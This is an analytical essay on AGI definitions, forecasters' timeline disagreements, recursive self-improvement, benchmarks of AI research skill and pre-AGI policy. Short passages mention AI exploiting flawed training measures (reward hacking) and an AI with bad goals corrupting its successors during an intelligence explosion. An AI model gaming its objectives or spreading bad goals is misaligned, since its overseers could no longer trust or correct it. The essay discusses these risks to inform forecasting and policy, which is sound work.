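*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, sets out what a definition would need before independent people could use it to settle a claim about AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, and keeps the ratings separate because an average could hide a serious weakness.

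The criteria help show what is wrong with Brockman's claim. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter, but it also has a shorter definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web reports alongside the claim. The paper rates the charter's definition, and the ratings for the shorter one in the table below come from applying the same rules.

| Criterion | What a good definition provides | "Generally smarter than humans" | OpenAI's charter |
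|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test whose result competent people would agree on | Low: there is no test | Partial |
| Generality | A range of fields that nobody can change after seeing the results | Low: it names no fields | Partial |
| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether the system must set its own goals | Low: it doesn't mention autonomy | Partial |
| Comparison | A precise standard or group of people | Low: it doesn't specify which humans | Partial |
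| Stability | A threshold that keeps its meaning, with a record of any changes | Low: there is no fixed threshold | Partial |

OpenAI's charter is imprecise, but it at least refers to work, which people can observe and price. OpenAI's president made the company's boldest statement about AGI when its simpler definition, which is almost impossible to test, was also in circulation.

The paper also examines who controls the definition of AGI and who gains if AGI is said to have been reached. OpenAI wrote both of its definitions and can change them. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. No outside body has to confirm a claim, since the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer has that job, and Brockman left the decision to each reader. He could still be right, but his statement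 is weak evidence because nobody could show it to be wrong.

The paper's worked example uses a slightly more definite claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. This claim can hold if AGI means doing better than people on a chosen set of tasks. It fails if AGI requires an educated adult's full range of abilities, or efficient learning of new puzzles. If AGI is defined by replacing workers, the claim can't be judged without evidence from the labor market. The paper argues that people who make such claims combine an easy test ("many tasks") with a comparison that sounds demanding ("a well-educated adult") without saying so.

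The evidence for one of those verdicts is now out of date. The paper relied on a 2025 contest, in which the best entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, to show that AI couldn't learn new puzzles. Astra has since mastered the next version of the test, but given ARC Prize's warning, that isn't enough to change the verdict to a pass. The paper also acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, designed the criteria and assigned the ratings, so it isn't clear that other people would reach the same results.

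People who claim that general AI has already arrived can object that the strict definitions are too strict. If a system does most of what educated adults are paid to do, it may seem unreasonable to withhold the label because its memory works differently. The paper accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to use. Its only condition is that people make the argument openly, and disclose what they stand to gain, before they announce that AI has met the definition.

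### Which definitions do current systems meet?

AI has already become general if "general" refers only to breadth, but it has not become better than humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Most of the dispute is about whether AI meets an intermediate standard, which requires a system to be both broad and about as capable as people.

| Definition | Met by late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
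| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Yes | Language models have had this breadth for years |
| The Nature essay: general intelligence by the standard for individual people | Yes, if failures at everyday tasks don't rule it out | Models reach expert level in several fields |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in all ten mental abilities | Probably not | Models still struggle to retain what they learn |
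| Amodei's "powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Probably not | AI proves famous theorems but fails most whole research projects in physics |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No | Much of this work is physical, and agents still fail most freelance projects |
| LEAP: above the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | No | Falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail |
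| Hassabis: every human cognitive capability | No | Lasting learning from experience is still missing |
| TED-AI: top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | The physics projects alone show a large gap |
| Nadella: 10 percent annual growth in the world economy | No | The economy is growing much more slowly |
| Genewein and colleagues: the median human on most cognitive tasks | Can't be judged | There is no agreed list of tasks |
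| Levels of AGI, "Competent": the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Can't be judged | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| OpenAI's shorter definition: "generally smarter than humans" | Can't be judged | It specifies neither the humans nor the tasks |

The two Metaculus questions were both unresolved in mid-2026. At the other extreme, every AI system meets the US government's definition of "Super Intelligence".

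Reasonable people could disagree about whether current models meet the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues. The models beat the median person at mathematics, coding, writing and medical questions, which make up a large part of many lists of cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless describe them as not yet general enough. Testing Astra or Fable 5.2 by the method of Burnell and colleagues could narrow the disagreement. If a model scored above the median on all ten faculties, it would be hard to deny that it had met the standard. The faculties on which a model is most likely to fall short include learning, attention and metacognition, which existing tests cover poorly.

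## What do AI timelines gain and lose from the distinction?

Forecasters should keep distinguishing between narrow and general AI, even though whether AI is already general depends on the definition. The distinction keeps people from concluding too much from one spectacular result and helps them notice when they disagree only about words. Its serious drawback is that people may dismiss a system as narrow when the one thing it does well could change everything else.

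### What forecasters gain

When AI proves a famous theorem, a forecaster has to decide how much to change a prediction about when AI could, say, run a school. The proof is strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics, but it is evidence about running a school only if something connects the two, such as a training method that works for both. A forecaster who distinguishes narrow performance from general capability has to identify that connection and defend it.

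The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he nevertheless calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast therefore depends on a further claim about how AI research works, which readers can examine separately from the mathematical results.

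The distinction also helps separate disagreements about what terms mean from disagreements about what will happen. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Tom, both expect an Automated Coder (AC), the AI Futures Project's milestone for software engineering, in 2028. Ana expects TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in 2029, while Tom expects it in 2040. Ana uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, but Tom uses it for an AI that can replace a company's programmers.

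| | AC | TED-AI | Date given for "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Tom | 2028 | 2040 | 2028 |

Tom expects broad, expert-level AI eleven years later than Ana does, but their AGI dates alone would suggest that they nearly agree and that Tom expects slightly faster progress. When they give both dates, they can see that they agree about coding and disagree widely about what happens afterward. Another record on a programming test would do very little to resolve that disagreement. It would be more useful to find out whether models that improve at programming also improve at other tasks, such as negotiating contracts.

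Forecasters face the same ambiguity in practice. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host asked why the scenario *AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving so soon. Lifland first asked whether the host meant AI better than the top human at every task, because his answer would depend on the milestone. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

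Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects abilities to spread more slowly than *AI 2027* does. According to the software company MindStudio, his median estimate is around 2033 for AI that beats all humans at jobs as different as process engineering in a chip factory and outmaneuvering a politician. That is two to three years after his date for the automation of AI research. The difference from *AI 2027* is larger than it looks because *AI 2027* counts from the automation of coding, while Greenblatt counts from the automation of research as a whole, which is harder.

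### Why "AGI" became less useful

Helen Toner argues that the term AGI used to be helpful but is now misleading. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every existing system was far from all of them, people could use the term to point toward much more capable, general-purpose AI. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Someone who hears that AGI is two years away can no longer tell which definition the speaker means, and AI may meet some definitions many years before others.

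In Toner's experience, people mostly use the term for two purposes. Some want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests they say exactly that, or talk about superintelligence, which is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to point toward. Others want to predict that the world will change abruptly. She thinks they should name the milestone that would cause the change, and she gives four examples. She doesn't discuss how broad a system each milestone would require, but the requirements clearly differ.

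| Milestone | What could follow, according to Toner | Breadth required |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion | One field |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive, permanent job loss | The ability to learn almost any job |
| AI that no longer needs humans for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people | Many fields, including physical work |
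| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat AI | None in particular |

The second milestone resembles the "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" that critics of AGI have proposed as a replacement. The first and last don't require general AI, so even an accurate forecast of AGI's arrival might not help people predict when AI might automate its own development or become conscious.

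Toner's milestones are a clear improvement, but "superintelligence" is not a safe replacement for "AGI". One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of "superintelligence" were already appearing, and the US government now applies the word to spam filters.

Public debate also needs words that ordinary people will use, which is a good argument for keeping "AGI". A voter who has never heard of an Automated Coder may still know that AGI would be very important. Toner quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who says that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over. Both phrases appear in the definition of TED-AI. A European venture investor commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that too many well-educated friends stopped reading its work because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms.

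Toner's solution is to describe vivid events, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. That makes the stakes clear, but such events would come too late to serve as warnings, because people would need to make the important decisions about AI long before then. Keeping the familiar term "AGI" and adding a short explanation is probably better. "AGI may come soon, by which I mean AI that could learn any office job in a week" is easy to understand and leaves much less room for confusion.

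### Could skill in AI research spread to every other field?

The hardest case for the distinction is an AI that is superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else. Such a system would be narrow, like AlphaGo. But AlphaGo could only improve play at Go, whereas this system would lead to better AI, which might be good at medicine, law and running schools.

Genewein and colleagues call this recursive improvement and treat it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger systems, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together. They add that recursive improvement can begin before full automation, since AI is plausibly already producing better training data for its successors.

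The AI Futures Project's forecasting model follows this route in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches AC. Programmers then no longer limit how quickly a company can test ideas, so progress depends mainly on the company's computing power for experiments and how well it chooses them. In the second stage, AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, a skill called *research taste*. In the third, AI makes discoveries that improve AI further, and its abilities grow across other fields until it reaches TED-AI and then superintelligence.

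A simple example shows what the first two stages contribute. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with five spent writing code and five spent running experiments on computer chips. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five days, so research goes only twice as fast, however good the AI is at programming. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that it needs only half as many, the project takes two and a half days, a quarter of the original time, just as it would if the chips were twice as fast.

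Whether the third stage becomes explosive depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose each round of improvements multiplies the speed of research by $s$, and multiplies the effort needed for the next round by $h$. If the first round takes a time $T_0$, then the round that follows $n$ earlier ones takes

$$T_n = T_0\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^n$$

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. If the effort needed grows by half each time, $h/s$ is 0.75, and the rounds take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. In theory, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. If the effort grows by a factor of 2.5 instead, the rounds take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research. The AI Futures model is much more complicated, but it is also sensitive to how growth in effort compares with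 growth in research speed, and nobody has measured either well.

Growth can't continue to infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions typically slow such processes long before then, which produces an S-shaped curve. But nobody knows whether the curve for AI research would flatten slightly above the level of the best human researchers or far beyond it.

Limited computing power is one thing likely to slow progress. In the ten-day project, perfect coding couldn't save more than half the time because the experiments still had to run. Researchers with better judgment can learn more from the same number of chips, but there must be some minimum number of experiments that even a perfect researcher would need.

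Slow experiments add to the problem, because some effects appear only in large models, which can take months to train. A better training method also doesn't improve an AI's own abilities until someone trains a new model with it. When the AI Futures Project allowed for this delay in its August update, extremely fast transitions to superintelligence became less likely in its model.

Even if AI research goes very fast, improvements could fail to spread to fields where answers are hard to check. A company can measure in minutes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a change in how a school teaches reading may take years to show results, and people may then disagree about what caused them. Even in mathematics, confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take up to a century, a problem that Patel discussed with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos.

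Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responds to this kind of objection in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly, and AI will learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. People become good school principals despite slow and ambiguous feedback, so a machine that learned as efficiently as people do could too. The argument works if automated researchers can discover such a way of learning, but they would have to do it by running experiments they can measure, and it isn't obvious that those experiments would reveal it.

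### How much AI research can AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

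The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Abilities are uneven even within AI research, so a forecast for "AI research" can obscure a weak ability, as a forecast for AGI can on a larger scale.

The effect on a company's speed is smaller than these percentages may suggest. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the company would work 1.85 times as fast. At 79 percent it would work almost five times as fast, and at 25 percent only 1.3 times. Real gains would be lower, since people have to check what the agents produce. Success rates on tasks that take a few hours are also weak evidence of how agents would do on projects that take months.

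Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on the agents, so the agents are clearly valuable. But Udinmwen also quotes OpenAI's statement that "humans are still central to AI development", which is consistent with the success rates.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads." Its September report, cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, put that share at more than 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February. The increase is large, but "leads" doesn't specify how much people still contribute. The doubling in pace that METR found there applies, according to Patel, to well-scoped tasks, which someone has to choose.

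*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure research judgment separately from coding. Its eight open-ended tasks include choosing training data for language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested can only describe experiments and draw conclusions from them. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single chip and reports back. The tested AI then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

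Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budget and coding agent, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If the baseline needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and an AI needed 10, the AI's *compute multiplier* is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The result shows that AI can choose experiments better than strong professionals, but not that Opus 5.5 is better than every human, because there were only three experts per task on average.

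Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure is the quality of the final results, regardless of how much chip time the AI used. By this measure, the best models have doubled their performance only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, a year of progress multiplies the score on the first measure by 16 and the score on the second by less than 2.

Models have thus become much faster at reaching results that a human expert can reach, while their ability to surpass those results has grown slowly. The ability to surpass them seems more important for an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers would soon have to find improvements that no person has found. However, the two scores use different units, and a result that counts as twice as good may be far more than twice as hard to get.

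In the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, the models adjusted, combined or modified existing methods but invented no new components. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this is weak evidence that AI lacks creativity. The tasks evidently reward skillful use of known ideas, so they can't show whether AI would do well on a problem that requires a new one.

The tasks are also easier to check than much of frontier research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the AI is told exactly what to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts never worked with the scoring method hidden. Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was significant. The best humans first measured how much scores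 varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

*TasteVal* doesn't test another part of research judgment, which is choosing what problem to work on. Researchers at Anthropic tried to measure this with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that records which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. A model that scored 90 percent might have better judgment than most researchers, or it might just be good at predicting which proposals they like.

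To illustrate what their results could imply, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The probability that better research judgment alone would keep accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in frontier research as on tasks that need only one chip. Still, measurements of one narrow ability, choosing experiments, moved a forecast for AI that surpasses people at virtually everything by more than a year and a half, with no new evidence about law or medicine.

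Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An AI that trained its own successor from start to finish would be easier to recognize. In May, Clark (2026) predicted in *Import AI 455* that an example would appear within a year or two, though not in 2026, and thought it might involve a model well behind the frontier.

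### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

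Patel knows that not every field resembles mathematics, so he argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which AI has succeeded. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, whereas an AI company wants a model that trains more efficiently, even if nobody can explain why it does.

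One of his examples is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but according to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified *attention*, a way for a model to connect distant parts of a text, as promising. If progress often consists of persistently trying combinations of known ideas, AI should be very good at it.

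Patel argues that better AI research would improve AI at everything else because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many fields. Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress into a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

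Cindy Wu objects that defining what to improve is most of the work, because an AI that optimizes a poor measure will learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Patel suggests measures that seem hard to exploit, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also argues that better training data has come mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else. These answers are good for general learning ability but less convincing for a job such as video editing, where someone has to recognize good work before a model can learn to produce it.

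The speed that Patel expects is also hard to reach through research alone. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so he expects roughly six years of progress in one, and much of the progress since then came from more and better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute from three trends: chips become 1.5 times as powerful for the same price, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If the supply of chips kept growing at its usual pace, algorithms would have to improve twelve times as fast as usual to produce six years of progress in one. Under a higher estimate they mention, in which algorithms become six times as efficient each year, algorithms would have to improve about ten times as fast as usual. This calculation treats chips and algorithms as interchangeable, which is only roughly true, but it suggests that Patel's scenario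 requires far more than the doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that an acceleration of this size will happen soon. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data keep finding better ways to use them, until they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

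An earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, helps explain his caution. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which people sometimes describe as an increase in horsepower but which also involved changes in agriculture, transportation, law, finance and cities. These changes happened at about the same time and depended on one another. Very smart AI would likewise be only one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

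Patel and Erdil therefore make different assumptions about how progress spreads. Patel assumes that one general advance in learning can raise ability in every field at once, so the most important thing to forecast is the automation of AI research. Erdil thinks an advance in research methods has much less effect without more chips, more real-world data and changes in other parts of the economy, all of which take time.

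The forecasters' dates exaggerate their disagreement. Patel's 2030 is for AI that is at least as good as the best experts in every field, whereas Erdil's 2040 is for full automation. AI could match every expert years before companies had built enough robots and data centers to automate all work. Their answers to the same question are more informative. When asked about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50 percent. Erdil gave about 20 percent, which is lower but still substantial for such a drastic change.

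Erdil expects narrow progress to continue. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He can predict these achievements and still keep a median of 2040 because he doesn't think they will quickly lead to everything else.

Past progress gives each of them some support. Patel is right that GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3, including many tasks nobody had in mind when developing its learning methods. But its abilities are still very uneven, and the improvement required far more chips and data. The most useful new evidence would come from fields companies haven't trained their models for, and another theorem would make much less difference to their disagreement. If such a field improved sharply soon after AI became much better at AI research, without a large increase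 in chips or data, Erdil would have good reason to choose an earlier date.

### Policy before AGI

Governments can prepare for a dangerous narrow ability without a date for AGI. AI has found flaws in the Linux kernel, and an attacker could use the same skill to break into computers. The harm to victims would be the same whether or not the AI could also run a shop. A law that took effect only when experts declared that AGI had arrived would do nothing to address such attacks before then.

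A narrow ability can also become more dangerous even if the best models stop improving, because it becomes cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a search for software flaws that costs $100,000 today would cost about $100 in five years. Defenders could afford more searches too, and Genewein and colleagues expect both sides to use AI much more. But attackers need only one flaw that defenders have missed or not yet fixed, so governments have reason to help defenders start early.

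Skill in AI research may deserve attention even sooner, because it could leave less time to deal with every other risk. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might justify legislation or industry limits. AI's abilities could grow faster than safety research and public understanding. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. A single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive lead. A system could create all these problems even if it couldn't do most human jobs.

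Some people in the industry already base proposals on AI's ability to automate AI research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules because of the dangers of accelerating progress (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important ability to track.

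Other policies depend on breadth. An AI that can find security flaws would threaten only a few occupations, so a government would learn little from it about when to prepare for mass unemployment. The government should pay more attention to whether AI can learn a new job from experience. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that this ability, which researchers call continual learning, would probably arrive shortly before AGI. He guessed that researchers might mostly solve it by January 2029 or 2030, though some Anthropic employees expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. If Kokotajlo is right about the order, a government that starts preparing only after AI masters continual learning will have little time before AGI arrives.
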